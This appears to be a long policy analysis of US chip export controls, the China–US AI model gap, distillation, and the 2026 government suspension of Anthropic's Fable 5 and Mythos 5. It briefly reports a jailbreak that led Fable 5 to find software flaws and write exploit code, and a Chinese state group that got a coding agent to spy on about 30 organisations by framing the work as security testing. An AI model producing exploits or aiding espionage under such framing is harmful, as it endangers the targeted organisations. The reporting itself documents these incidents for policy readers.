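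Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or longer if it loses all overseas computing power, according to unnamed sources in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). If each new Moonshot model were five months behind the best American one at release, and American models improved steadily, a six-month release cycle would leave Moonshot's newest model eight months behind on average and 11 months behind just before the next release. With a 12-month cycle, it would be 11 months behind on average and 17 months behind just before the next release.

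The chip rental market reacted quickly. The Business Times reported that Asian data centres were approaching American customers to replace Chinese demand, and that the hourly price of renting an Nvidia B300 chip had fallen 7% since the end of October, from $7.72 to $7.19.

### Moving work to Huawei and Cambricon chips

DeepSeek's V4-Pro model can run on several configurations of Huawei's Ascend chips through the open-source project vLLM Ascend, according to *US signals tighter chip curbs as China advances domestic alternatives* (Tao, 2026), an article in the state-run Global Times. A Chinese customer can therefore use one of the country's best models without a US licence or a foreign data centre. An analyst Tao quotes says Ascend chips and those of Cambricon, a smaller Chinese designer, can already handle many inference tasks, which involve running a trained model.

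Inference is easier to move than training. An operator can split users among many separate groups of chips, and a slow group delays only its own users. In training, thousands of chips work on one model and constantly exchange results, so slow connections, faulty chips and immature software delay the whole job. Even a Chinese telecom expert who was optimistic about cheap AI services told the Global Times that the gap between the top Chinese and US models "could persist for quite some time", because large training clusters cost so much.

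Chinese chips are still much slower than Nvidia's. In June 2026, Feith of the Hudson Institute, a conservative think tank, testified that Nvidia's leading chips were five to eight times as powerful as Huawei's best, and that the gap could reach 17 times by 2027. Huawei's Ascend 950PR, then three months old, trailed Nvidia's H100 from 2022. Feith favours strict controls, but his figures come from published specifications and company roadmaps. Alibaba's chief executive said in September that its new Zhenwu V900 was the most powerful AI chip in China, but that does not mean it is close to Nvidia's best.

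Chip output is a bigger problem than chip speed. The Institute for Progress estimates that Huawei will produce only 1% to 2% as much advanced AI computing capacity as the United States in 2026. It estimates US production at about 6.89 million B300-equivalents, so Huawei's would be roughly 70,000 to 140,000. The chipmaker SMIC reported monthly capacity of about 1.12 million wafers (in eight-inch equivalents) at the end of September, up 10% from a year earlier, but that total covers many kinds of chips and is a poor guide to AI processor output.

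High-bandwidth memory is probably the tightest limit. Chinese factories can make processor dies in fairly large numbers, but Huawei also needs memory stacks to finish an AI chip, and these are scarce. CXMT, a Chinese memory maker, is trying to fill the shortage but will probably not expand production substantially until 2027 or 2028. The US government is considering further restrictions on sales of AI memory and chipmaking equipment, according to Deccan Chronicle's *US Chip Curbs Threaten to Derail China’s AI Labs* (2026).

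China can partly make up for slow chips by using more of them. Li (2026) writes in the Global Times article *China or US, who has the ticket to the finals* that the Sugon 8000, a cluster of 100,000 Chinese-made processors in Zhengzhou, could meet 5% to 10% of the country's demand for AI output if used only for inference. If that is right, 10 to 20 such clusters could meet all of China's current demand. They would need one to two million processors, though, and demand is growing fast.

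### Designing models that need less compute

DeepSeek trained its V3 and R1 models on Nvidia's H800, a version of the H100 with slower connections that Nvidia made for China. Epoch AI estimates that V3 took 3.4 × 10²⁴ operations to train, about a sixth as many as OpenAI's GPT-4. Yet a March 2025 version of V3 scored 136.5 on Epoch's index of model capabilities, 11 points above the original GPT-4.

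Much of the saving comes from a design called mixture of experts, in which the model uses only a few of its parameters for each token, a short piece of text. Alibaba's Qwen3-235B has 235 billion parameters but uses 22 billion at a time. A common rule of thumb estimates training compute like this:

operations ≈ 6 × active parameters × training tokens

Epoch's estimate of 4.8 × 10²⁴ operations for Qwen3-235B implies about 36 trillion training tokens. If all 235 billion parameters had been active, training on the same text would have taken almost 11 times as much compute. Activating only some of the parameters does not save memory, because the chips still have to store all of them.

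American developers can use the same methods. OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-120b, released in August 2025, took about as much compute to train as Alibaba's Qwen3-235B, but the July 2025 version of Qwen3-235B scored almost six points higher on Epoch's index. Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking scored 145 in November 2025 after an estimated 4.2 × 10²⁴ training operations. GPT-5 had scored 150 three months earlier with about 16 times as much training compute, by Epoch's speculative estimate. These totals cover only the training run itself, so they exclude failed experiments and do not measure how much a developer gained from distillation.

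Z.ai is trying to make its models more efficient while also planning a larger one. In late November it released GLM-5.4, which builds on an existing model with 750 billion parameters, and said a new design lets it match models with two to three trillion. According to The Business Times, the company had planned to release GLM-5.5, with about three trillion parameters, in November but fell behind, partly because US companies had become better at preventing distillation. The new chip rule could delay the launch until the first quarter of 2027 or later. Z.ai's plan to train the larger model suggests that better design can't fully replace compute.

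### Publishing models for others to run

Moonshot released the parameters of Kimi K3 when it announced the model in July 2026, so American cloud companies can run K3 on chips that Moonshot cannot buy. In *Data centers full of U.S. chips are serving Chinese AI models*, Bresnick (2026) argues that the infrastructure behind America's lead in chips and cloud services also helps Chinese models spread.

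Within days of the announcement, Moonshot stopped accepting new K3 subscriptions because demand had surged and it was short of compute (Shen, 2026, *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3 faces GPU crunch amid US-China tech rivalry*). Customers who could not subscribe could still use K3 through another company, but that company collects much or all of the payment, and Moonshot gets no extra compute for training its next model.

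Although K3 is open, running it also takes a lot of hardware. Its 2.8 trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, would fill the memory of 20 H200 chips, which hold 141 gigabytes each, and handling users' requests would take more memory. GLM-5.4's 750 billion parameters would fit on six.

Chinese policy has encouraged open source since before the chip controls. The five-year plan that began in 2021 promoted open-source communities, and Xi Jinping called for open-source development at the World Artificial Intelligence Conference in 2026. *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem* (Jin, Kunievsky and colleagues, 2026) reports that Alibaba published over 100 versions of its Qwen 2.5 model in 2024, and that Z.ai and Moonshot also became more open.

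Developers who publish a model also get free improvements from outsiders. Jin and colleagues compared 189 official models from the two countries with 1,792 versions that other developers had adapted from them. In every size class, the best adapted versions repeatedly matched or beat the originals on standard tests. This is partly because outsiders made so many versions, including 207 of one small Qwen model, that some were bound to do well on a public test. The advantage shrank as models got larger, so Moonshot can expect less of this help with K3.

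Researchers in the United States and China mention Chinese open models in their papers at similar rates, but US patents almost never mention them. Jin and colleagues suspect that companies use these models and prefer not to disclose it. American companies may instead be avoiding them in commercial products.

### The gap between Chinese and US models

The size of the gap depends on the test. The Epoch Capabilities Index combines many tests into one score with a method called item response theory. For each test it estimates a difficulty, which is the capability a model needs to score 50%, and a slope, which measures how sharply results rise with capability. In its standard form the relationship is:

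expected score = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−slope × (capability − difficulty)))

A model whose capability equals a test's difficulty should score 50%. Hard tests therefore still separate strong models that all do well on easy ones.

Epoch AI found that Chinese models trailed the best US models by an average of seven months from 2023 to the end of 2025, with a range of four to 14 months. The table shows how the difference in scores changed. Its last column converts points to months using Epoch AI's estimate that the best score has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024.

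| Date | Leading Chinese model | Leading US model | Gap in points | Gap in months at 14 points a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | DeepSeek-R1, 139.3 | o1, 142.7 | 3.3 | 2.9 |
| August 2025 | Qwen3-235B, 145.3 | GPT-5, 150.0 | 4.7 | 4.1 |
| December 2025 | Qwen3-Max, 145.3 | Gemini 3 Pro, 154.0 | 8.7 | 7.5 |
| July 2026 | Kimi K3, 155.5 | Claude Fable 5, 160 | 4.5 | 3.8 |

The gap grew through 2025, then fell by about half in the first seven months of 2026. The K3 score, with a 90% interval of 153.9 to 158.2, is a preliminary calculation by the blogger scaling01 in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (2026). Other scores are also uncertain by several points, so the small differences between rows mean little.

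Converting the gap in points into months is also rough, because progress comes in jumps. Epoch AI found that from January to May 2026 the best open-weight models trailed the best closed ones by eight points but only four months. K3's lag was 4.4 to 5.3 months by scaling01's estimate, which was based on when US models had first reached the same level.

The same method gave K3 a much smaller lag of 1.2 to 1.6 months on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which comes from an independent testing company. Tasks for AI agents and short coding problems make up 58% of that index, and K3 is good at both. K3 did worse on FrontierMath, a test of hard mathematics, where it scored below the seven-month-old GPT-5.2 Pro. Epoch's index is the better guide to general ability, but the Artificial Analysis figure may be closer to the gap a company buying a coding assistant would notice.

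Trends in July 2026 pointed to Chinese models overtaking American ones on the Artificial Analysis index in late 2027. That looks optimistic given the latest result, from early December, when Moonshot's newer Kimi K3.1 Pro trailed the top closed models by 11 to 12 points, according to EconoTimes' *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level* (2026). On a third measure, the Progress Index, the same model matched a US system 93 days later.

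The gap looks smaller when measured as a percentage. Bloomberg Intelligence's measure of the gap averaged 10% to 15% over a year, then fell to 9% in May 2026 and 6% in June, according to *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026). China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) put the gap at around 3% in October, and Caixin Global (2026) reported a gap of 2.7% from Stanford's AI Index in April. But a small percentage gap can mean a large difference in performance. If one model scores 97 out of 100 and another scores 94, the gap is about 3%, yet the second model makes twice as many mistakes.

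Public benchmarks may overstate the abilities of Chinese models. According to the forum discussion *Chinese AI models are ~8 months behind and falling further behind*, a US government evaluation in May 2026 found that DeepSeek did better on public benchmarks than on tasks its developers could not have seen. One participant fairly objected that only the US government could run some of those tests.

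The figures also leave out models that US companies had not released publicly. Anthropic gave selected partners access to Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, and scaling01 estimates its score at 161. If the trend as of July 2026 continued, Chinese models would reach that score around March 2027, 11 months after Mythos Preview. Four to five months is therefore a reasonable estimate of the gap between public models in mid-2026, but the gap between the best models in each country's laboratories was probably larger.

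### Do the controls slow China or speed up its self-sufficiency?

Supporters of the controls argue that AI progress depends increasingly on scale. A developer with more chips can train larger models, run more experiments and serve more users, and China cannot yet make enough good chips to keep up. Anthropic and others add that if AI systems will soon do most of the work of building their successors, a compute lead over the next year or two could decide who stays ahead. Rhodium Group points out that this also affects safety policy, because those who want American companies to slow down believe the United States can do so only if China slows down too.

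On this view, Chinese chips should fall further behind, Chinese developers should release models later and struggle to serve their users, and the capability gap should grow.

Critics argue that the controls give China a protected market for its own chips while depriving American companies of revenue they need for research. The Washington technology-policy think tank ITIF (2025) noted that Nvidia expected to lose $5.5 billion from the restrictions on the H20, and argued that blocking such sales speeds up China's efforts to become self-sufficient in chips. The Cipher Brief accepts that the controls gained time but says they also created a parallel industry beyond Western influence. Nvidia's Jensen Huang would rather keep Chinese developers dependent on American chips. If these critics are right, Chinese chips should catch up, developers should switch away from Nvidia by choice, and the gap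 between Chinese and American models should stay small.

So far, the hardware figures support the case for the controls. Four years after the first broad controls, Huawei's chip output is tiny compared with America's, and its best chips are falling further behind Nvidia's. But factories take years to build, so critics of the controls could still be right about the 2030s.

The gap between US and Chinese models on Epoch's index widened in 2025 and narrowed in early 2026, so it gives some support to both supporters and critics of the chip limits. Sales of the H200 cannot explain the narrowing, because Moonshot announced K3 two days after US officials confirmed the first, "trivial" shipments. Rented and smuggled chips may explain some of it. *Fighting Hubris in AI Strategy* (Goujon, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) rates the United States and its allies as dominant in semiconductors but level with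 China in AI models. That rating overstates China's position in models, but the gap in models is much smaller than the gap in chips.

The delays reported since November suggest that the controls slow Chinese developers, at least in the short term. Executives at Tencent and people close to Moonshot and Z.ai expect later releases. They may have reasons to exaggerate, but if Chinese chips were ready to replace Nvidia's, losing access to rented Nvidia chips would matter less.

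H200 sales help Chinese companies train models in the short term but do not seem to have changed Beijing's push for domestic chips, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape*. Beijing even told companies to pause their H200 orders after Washington had approved them. Controls may well have strengthened China's wish for self-sufficiency, but it did not weaken when they were loosened. The weakest part of the case against the controls is therefore the argument that selling chips to China would keep it dependent on American ones.

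Rhodium Group has estimated, for two US policies, how many times more compute the United States would have than Chinese firms could use. The more permissive policy would let Chinese companies rent compute through US cloud providers. The stricter one would enforce limits on renting and smuggling and withdraw the H200 licences.

| US policy | 2027 | 2030, if Chinese chip output grows slowly | 2030, if it grows quickly |
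|---|---|---|---|
| Permissive | 7 | 5 | 3 |
| Strict | 12 | 17 | 5 |

By these estimates, strict controls would leave China with relatively less compute for the rest of the decade even if, as critics argue, they sped up its chip industry. If Chinese chip output grew quickly under strict controls and slowly under permissive ones, the American lead in 2030 would be five to one under either policy, but in 2027 it would be much larger under the strict one. The critics' best reply is that after 2030 a self-sufficient China would be free of American pressure and might sell chips to the rest of the world.

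### Why the effect of the controls is hard to isolate

Measuring the effect of the controls would require knowing how Chinese AI would have developed without them, which no one can observe. The controls have also never been fully in force.

Smuggling alone is large enough to make the effect of the chip limits hard to judge. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates with 90% confidence that smugglers brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China through 2025. The median estimate, 660,000, would be about a third of the country's compute. If it is correct, China's progress in 2025 is better evidence of what its developers could do under leaky controls than of what strict controls would achieve. Enforcement also varied with politics. According to reports cited by Rhodium Group, the Commerce Department paused its investigation of Megaspeed after Nvidia's top lawyer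 contacted BIS, and it blacklisted the company only after the scandal broke.

Stockpiles delay the effect of new chip restrictions. DeepSeek presumably bought its H800s before the United States restricted them in October 2023, and it was still using them to train V3 a year later. The companies that received H200s in 2026 can likewise keep using them now that Nvidia has stopped shipping them.

The rules have also changed too often for a clean before-and-after comparison. The US government tightened or loosened them at least six times between October 2022 and November 2026. A developer that released a model in mid-2026 might have used chips bought under three different sets of rules.

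Other factors also affect the gap between American and Chinese developers, in both directions. American developers have much more private capital, which would keep them ahead even without controls. Chinese developers can use methods that others have already found, and distillation makes that easier. US companies also hold back some of their strongest models because of safety or legal concerns, which makes the gap look smaller. The stall in Z.ai's GLM-5.5 began before the November rule, so the rule was not its only cause.

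### A study of US policy and open models in China

Jin and colleagues tried to measure whether Chinese developers responded to US policy by turning to open models. They counted "forks" on GitHub, a website where programmers share code. A developer who forks a project copies it into their own account, usually to use or change it.

The researchers chose four events: the CHIPS Act of August 2022, the chip controls of October 2022 and October 2023, and a further revision in December 2024. Using activity they associated with China and with the United States, they compared forks of projects related to large language models with forks of other projects in the five weeks before and after each event. Subtracting the change in other projects should remove the effect of anything that influenced all software activity in a country, such as a public holiday.

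Around the four events, weekly forks of language-model projects rose by 0.143 per project in the Chinese series, or about one extra fork a week for every seven projects, and by 0.012 in the American one. The difference was largest around the export controls that directly limited access to chips. Chinese researchers also published relatively more on saving compute after October 2022, including work on compressing models and running them on small devices.

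These results cannot support a causal claim, and Jin and colleagues mostly avoid making one, writing that the changes are "associated with" US policy. One problem is that they inferred developers' locations from the time of day, assigning forks made in the first 18 hours to China and later ones to the United States. GitHub's public records use Coordinated Universal Time, in which the "Chinese" hours include the whole working day in India and Europe and the morning in New York.

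The timing of the events is also a problem. The first two were 59 days apart, so their five-week windows overlap. DeepSeek released V3 about three weeks after the December 2024 revision, and a major Chinese release could raise Chinese developers' interest in language models regardless of US policy. Subtracting the change in other software would not remove that effect.

Five weeks is also too short for most developers to run out of chips, so any response to the controls would reflect news and expectations more than an actual shortage. The study is reasonable evidence that interest in open models rose around the time of these events, probably including in China. But a fork is only a copy of some code, so the study cannot show whether the controls made Chinese models better or worse.

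## Who may use the strongest AI models

Chinese developers want American models as well as American chips, because a strong model helps with coding and research, and they can train their own models on its answers. Developers restricted to weaker models do this work more slowly or less well. Training on another model's output causes the most conflict, because it lets customers use a model to build a competing one.

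### Distillation

To distil a model, a developer asks it a very large number of questions and trains a new model on the answers, as Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* explains. The new model picks up some of the older one's abilities without its developer having to discover how to produce them from scratch. Developers routinely distil their own large models into smaller ones that cost less to run. The dispute is about distilling someone else's model without permission, which American developers' terms of service generally forbid when the aim is to build a competitor.

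Anthropic has made the most detailed accusations. In February 2026 it said that DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax had held more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. It attributed more than 13 million of the exchanges to MiniMax and about 150,000 to DeepSeek.

Sixteen million exchanges is little text compared with a full training run. Assuming 2,000 tokens each, they would total 32 billion tokens, less than 0.1% of the roughly 36 trillion that Alibaba used for Qwen3-235B. That is too little to replace the first stage of training, but it could help a good deal in the later stages, when developers use a much smaller set of good examples to teach a model to reason or use tools.

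Outsiders can't check Anthropic's figures because only Anthropic has the logs, and Anthropic competes with the companies it accuses. DeepSeek's researchers denied a similar accusation from OpenAI when *Nature* published the paper on DeepSeek's R1 model in September 2025. They said they had not copied reasoning examples from OpenAI's models, though the web pages they trained on contained some AI-written text. That denial does not cover the later claims about Claude. The delay to Z.ai's GLM-5.5 may be better evidence that distillation matters, because *The Business Times* attributed the delay partly to American companies' success in preventing distillation.

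Developers also restrict who may become a customer. Since September 2025 Anthropic has refused to serve companies that are more than 50% owned by firms from countries where it does not sell, such as China, wherever those companies operate. Alibaba's Singapore subsidiary therefore can't buy access to Claude, much as it can't receive advanced Nvidia chips without a US licence. But a Chinese citizen working for a bank in Paris could still use Claude. In June 2026 the US government imposed a limit based on each user's nationality, which had much wider effects.

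### Export control of model weights

The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 introduced the first US export control on AI models, which applied to their parameters, also called weights. The new category, 4E091, covered closed models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, according to the law firm Faegre Drinker. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) also claimed authority over some weights produced abroad. It warned American cloud companies to be careful when a foreign firm's US subsidiary trained an advanced model on their machines and then asked for the weights.

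The threshold was high enough that the control would not have covered GPT-5, if Epoch AI's speculative estimate of about 6.7 × 10²⁵ training operations is right. The rule also exempted open-weight models because their weights were already public.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) removed category 4E091, the control on model weights, when it repealed most of the rule on 19 November 2026, Morrison Foerster notes. The control had existed for 22 months, and BIS says it never enforced the rule.

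The repeal did not affect the underlying statute, the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. BIS can still write a new control on models, place a technology in a temporary category while it works out a permanent one, or send a single company an "is informed" letter. The government used such a letter against Anthropic five months before the repeal.

### The suspension of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the two share an underlying model. Fable 5 was for general use and had strong safeguards against helping with cyberattacks. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and only selected partners in Project Glasswing, a cyber-defence programme, could use it. Amazon researchers then found a jailbreak, or a way round the safeguards, for Fable 5. They got the model to identify several software flaws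 and to write code showing how to exploit one of them.

At 5:21 p.m. Eastern time on 12 June, Anthropic received a government order to suspend access to both models for all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States. The order also covered Anthropic's foreign employees, according to the company's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). A US official confirmed to Bloomberg that the Commerce Department had sent it (*Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order*, 2026). The order was an "is informed" letter signed by Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, and it required a licence before any foreign person could use the models, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026).

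Anthropic could not reliably verify users' nationality in real time, so it turned both models off for everyone, including Americans. Its older models stayed available.

The two sides disagreed about how serious the jailbreak was. David Sacks, formerly the White House's lead adviser on AI, said that the jailbreak could make a cyber weapon work and that Anthropic had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model. Anthropic called the jailbreak narrow. It later reported that every model it tested could produce the same demonstration, including its own much smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 and Kimi K2.7, a model from the Chinese developer Moonshot. Anthropic had an interest in that result, but the claim is specific enough for others to check. If it is right, keeping Fable 5 from foreigners denied them little, at least for this technique, because a Chinese model could already do the same.

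On 26 June Lutnick exempted certain "trusted partners" and their foreign employees from the licence requirement for Mythos 5, along with Anthropic's own foreign staff. The government lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day, after 19 days. The German broadcaster DW reports that Lutnick lifted the controls after Anthropic agreed, among other things, to detect and address security risks proactively. Anthropic also promised the government earlier access to new models and their safeguards, and computing power for testing them. Fable 5 came back with a new filter that blocks the Amazon technique in over 99% of cases, but Anthropic concedes that the filter also blocks harmless requests more often during routine coding.

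The order also affected competition within the United States. The government reportedly had no plans to restrict other companies' models with similar abilities, so OpenAI could keep selling GPT-5.5 while Anthropic's best products were unavailable. But on 26 June, at the government's request, another American developer released its newest models only to a small group of partners, whom it had already identified to officials.

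*Dependence Day?*, by the French advisory council Conseil de l'IA et du numérique, interprets the order as an extension of the chip controls, meant partly to prevent another surprise from China like DeepSeek's R1. That may have been one motive, but the government's public case for the order was about cyberattacks.

### Whether using a model counts as an export

Commerce cited two legal grounds. Section 744.22(b) of the export regulations lets BIS require a licence when an item might reach military-intelligence users in countries such as China and Russia. Section 4817(b)(1) of the 2018 statute, as codified, allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. Neither section settles whether a company exports anything when its model answers a foreign user's question.

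The answer depends on what exactly the government is trying to control. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, separates three possibilities.

| Object of the control | People affected | Fit with export law |
|---|---|---|
| The model's weights | Foreign staff who handle them, and anyone who would receive a copy | Good |
| Dangerous outputs, such as code for an attack | Foreign users who request them | Arguable, if the output is information needed to make or use a controlled item |
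| Any use of the running model | All foreign users | Weak |

The June order covered any use of the models. BIS's earlier opinions on cloud services suggest that such use is not an export, since a user who sends a prompt receives an answer but not the weights.

Commerce's best response may be that access to a model is equivalent to a transfer because of distillation, in which a rival uses enough of the model's answers to reproduce some of its abilities. Harvard Law Review finds this unconvincing. BIS said in 2016 that a technology is not released merely because someone could gain access to it. The regulations also let American companies show foreigners in the United States a program's object code, the version that a computer runs, even though an expert can sometimes reconstruct the original source code from it. Distillation, like that reconstruction, is laborious and recovers only part of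 the original.

The military-intelligence ground is also weak because it applies to users connected with particular countries, while the order covered even Canadians and Britons. Mayer Brown calls a worldwide requirement on that basis unprecedented, though it accepts that the models' reported abilities gave BIS some reason to worry about foreign intelligence services.

Legion LegalTech, an American customer with employees in Canada, sued on 23 June, arguing that Commerce had exceeded its powers. The government lifted the controls a week later, so it may avoid a ruling. Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told a House committee that other agencies had not reviewed the order and did not need to, according to S&P Global. BIS's November rule on remote access did not depend on the theory behind the June letter, because the rule regulated the chips themselves.

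The only control written for AI models is gone, and the government never enforced it. The improvised control worked within hours, because a company that receives such a letter must comply before contesting it.

### Developers in allied countries

Woodward and Rogoyski (2026) argue in *Sovereign by necessity?* that the June order turned a theoretical risk for American allies into a demonstrated one. Companies that had built Fable 5 into their products lost access in the middle of tasks. Buying the model through a large cloud platform didn't help, since Anthropic's duty to comply applied there too. Customers had no contractual remedy because the supplier was obeying the law.

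Woodward and Rogoyski argue that losing access to the strongest models would threaten an ally's security as well as its business continuity. Attackers can already use strong models, so companies and governments need comparable ones to find and fix weaknesses first. If Washington can withdraw those models in days, an ally might have to defend itself with inferior tools. It could not train its own instead, because the cost of the largest training runs has grown about 3.5-fold a year since 2020 and should pass $1 billion each by 2027. Woodward and Rogoyski recommend that allies negotiate guarantees of access, use suppliers from more than one country, and store the weights of a good open model along with enough hardware to run it.

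A stored model of this kind need not be very expensive. Moonshot recommends at least 64 processors for Kimi K3. At an assumed $30,000 each, the chips for one copy would cost about $1.9 million, before servers and power. A government or a large bank could easily afford that, but many start-ups could not. A single copy would also serve only a limited number of users.

The dependence may not matter much, however, if capable open models are this easy to obtain. Software tends to spread despite export controls. The United States restricted exports of strong encryption in the 1990s but had largely given up by 2000. A developer in Berlin who loses access to Fable 5 can switch to Kimi K3, which is only four to five months behind the best public American models on general tests. Woodward and Rogoyski reply that even controls that eventually fail can do damage in the meantime, and that nobody can guarantee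 the gap will stay small.

Their reply is fairly strong for cyber defence. In July 2026 British and American government testers tried Kimi K3 on 41 recent flaws in V8, the engine that runs code inside Google's Chrome browser. K3 never ran code of its choice on the target, the most serious outcome, while the most capable closed models did so on an average of 20 flaws. In a 32-step test on a simulated company network, K3 reached step 17 on average and the leading American models reached 28.5. But the testers had switched off the closed models' safeguards, so an ordinary customer in Berlin would not have had all of that ability even before the order.

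The objection seems stronger for most developers. Using a somewhat weaker model for nineteen days is a nuisance, and rival American models remained on sale throughout. The argument about dependence would be much stronger if a restriction lasted a year and covered every leading American company.

The next order could also be worse for allies. In June American developers lost Fable 5 at the same time as their foreign competitors, so they had good reason to complain. If AI companies learn to verify nationality reliably, the government could cut off only foreigners, with much less political opposition at home. The partial reopening on 26 June had a somewhat similar effect. American organisations that run and defend critical infrastructure regained access to Mythos 5, while foreign partners in Project Glasswing were still waiting on 30 June.

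Allied governments have noticed, and France's president warned that Europe could not build on models that someone might switch off overnight. CEPA, a think tank on transatlantic relations, argues that European and Asian customers are looking for less erratic suppliers, and that Chinese open models are an obvious choice. Woodward and Rogoyski compare the situation with satellite navigation. The United States kept the ability to deny others GPS in a crisis, and Europe paid for its own system, Galileo, despite decades of alliance. The comparison makes Europe's prospects look slightly better than they are, because a satellite network stays useful for much longer than a leading AI model.

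### Why access is harder to police than chips

Tech Policy Press points out that export law developed around transfers of an identifiable item from one party to another. A chip fits this model because it is a physical object, made by one of a few manufacturers, that a customs officer can in principle inspect. But access to an AI model consists of millions of short exchanges with people the provider never meets. A customer in a prohibited country can use a foreign address, a borrowed identity or a reseller, and a request for help with code looks much the same whoever sends it.

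In September 2025 Anthropic detected a group using its coding agent to spy on about 30 organisations. It attributed the group with high confidence to the Chinese state. The group had used ordinary commercial accounts, even though Anthropic does not sell in China, and had got the model to do the work by presenting it as legitimate security testing.

Providers have some advantages over chip exporters. They can close an account in seconds, whereas a smuggled processor will work for years, though closing an account doesn't recover the answers a rival has already collected. Providers can also look for suspicious patterns in what customers ask. Anthropic required Fable 5 customers to let it keep their data for 30 days to investigate jailbreaks, and it admits that this put it at a real disadvantage with customers. Closer surveillance might catch more distillation, but it would also give foreign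 companies another reason to choose a model they can run themselves.

Publishing a model's weights weakens any restriction further. Once Moonshot had published the weights of Kimi K3, neither the US nor the Chinese government could recall the copies, and users can train away the developer's safeguards. This limits what the US government can achieve by restricting American models. Graylin and Rosenwasser conclude that export controls cannot stop frontier AI from spreading.

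The US government could try to restrict open models too. In July 2026, reports that it was considering limits on Chinese open models prompted a protest on behalf of 179 founders and companies. Two days later, Microsoft, Nvidia, Meta and others issued a statement defending open weights. The leading developers of closed models did not sign the statement at first, and according to Woodward and Rogoyski, two of them were arguing the opposite case in Washington that week. They would gain commercially from limits on free competitors, though they may also believe what they say about the risks.

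A ban would be hard to enforce against someone who already has the files and a private cluster, but easier against cloud companies, which most users need because models as large as K3 require so much hardware. Those companies can check identities, keep logs and limit how much each customer uses. In a survey cited in the founders' protest, nearly half of the start-ups that responded ran most of their AI work on open-weight models, mainly through American providers or on their own machines. The US government therefore has more influence over who can use a Chinese open model at scale than over who can download it.

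## State support in China and the United States

Developers that are free to buy chips and use rival models still have to pay for them, and the Chinese and US governments both help with the cost. China does this largely through state investment funds, vouchers from city governments and cheap electricity, and it reserves some of this support for companies that use Chinese chips. The US government relies more on tax breaks and grants to chip factories, and leaves private investors to finance the data centres.

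Not all of this help is a subsidy under World Trade Organization rules, which define a subsidy as a financial contribution from a government or public body that gives the recipient better terms than the market would. It can be a grant, a loan, a purchase of shares, cheap goods or services, or a tax that the government chooses not to collect. A state fund that buys shares on terms a private investor would accept is therefore not giving a subsidy, even if no private investor was available. Other countries can generally act against a subsidy only if it favours particular companies, industries or regions.

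### Spending and financing

Chinese companies will invest about 932 billion yuan ($139 billion) in AI infrastructure in 2026, twice as much as in 2025, according to Rhodium Group's *Examining China's AI Financing*, published in September. American companies will invest around $800 billion in data centres. Rhodium expects China's total to pass 1.2 trillion yuan in 2027. It surveyed 13 Chinese firms: Alibaba, Tencent and Baidu; Huawei and the three state telecoms companies; the model developers Zhipu and MiniMax; and four independent data-centre operators.

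Part of the gap between the two countries comes from a shortage of chips. Tencent's capital expenditure fell in 2025 because it could not buy enough of them. But money is also getting tighter in both countries. The table shows free cash flow, which is the cash left from a company's operations after capital expenditure.

| | Alibaba, Tencent and Baidu | Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle |
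|---|---|---|
| Free cash flow, 2025 | 170 billion yuan (about $25 billion) | $191 billion |
| Free cash flow, first half of 2026 | −16 billion yuan (about −$2.4 billion) | $14 billion |
| Main sources of outside money | Share sales and bank loans | Long-term bonds |

The five American companies raised a net $163 billion in debt in the first half of 2026, compared with $90 billion in all of 2025. Chinese companies have not yet turned to the bond market, so their expansion depends more on share prices. *China's AI financing gap* (Stan, 2026) reports that the STAR 50, an index of technology companies listed in Shanghai, fell 43% between late July and late November.

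Chinese AI labs' revenue covers less than 8% of this year's spending. China's AI models together bring in about $10.7 billion a year, roughly a tenth of what OpenAI and Anthropic report between them. Logan Wright, who co-wrote the Rhodium survey, thinks money will probably limit Chinese AI more than chips will in the long run. It may already do so for start-ups, and DeepSeek's founder has said his company can't afford to train the largest models. Chinese AI start-ups raised $16.2 billion in the first quarter of 2026, while OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI alone raised about $172 billion, according to Bamboo Works' *China’s AI advances mask widening gap in private capital investment*. The two figures come from different databases, but the gap is too large for that to matter much.

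Neither country's total separates public money from private, and a dollar buys more in China, where labour and construction are cheaper. The totals also exclude some AI payments that companies don't book as capital expenditure. Tencent, for example, made about 51 billion yuan of AI-related prepayments in the second quarter of 2026, almost as much as its capital expenditure of 59 billion. Rhodium says that ByteDance's new spending plan contributed more than any other to this year's growth, yet ByteDance is not on its list of 13 firms.

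### State investment funds in China

Most Chinese state investment in young technology companies passes through government guidance funds, which invest public money in industries that Beijing wants to develop and try to attract private money alongside it. By the end of 2024 these funds had 7.7 trillion yuan ($1.1 trillion) in committed capital, according to Wang's *Why China's AI Bubble Is Also Industrial Policy*. That figure overstates what AI developers received because it includes money promised but not yet paid, funding for other priority industries, and infrastructure partnerships. Wang puts the share that went to AI-related firms between 2000 and 2023 at nearly a quarter, a category that includes companies that make chips or use AI in their products.

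The state became more important to Chinese start-ups as other investors pulled back. Foreign investors took part in 54.8% of Chinese venture deals by value in 2018 but only about 20% in 2023, partly because of tensions with the United States. Private Chinese investors also invested less after Beijing's crackdown on internet companies. In 2024 state-owned capital made up 82% of new money in venture funds.

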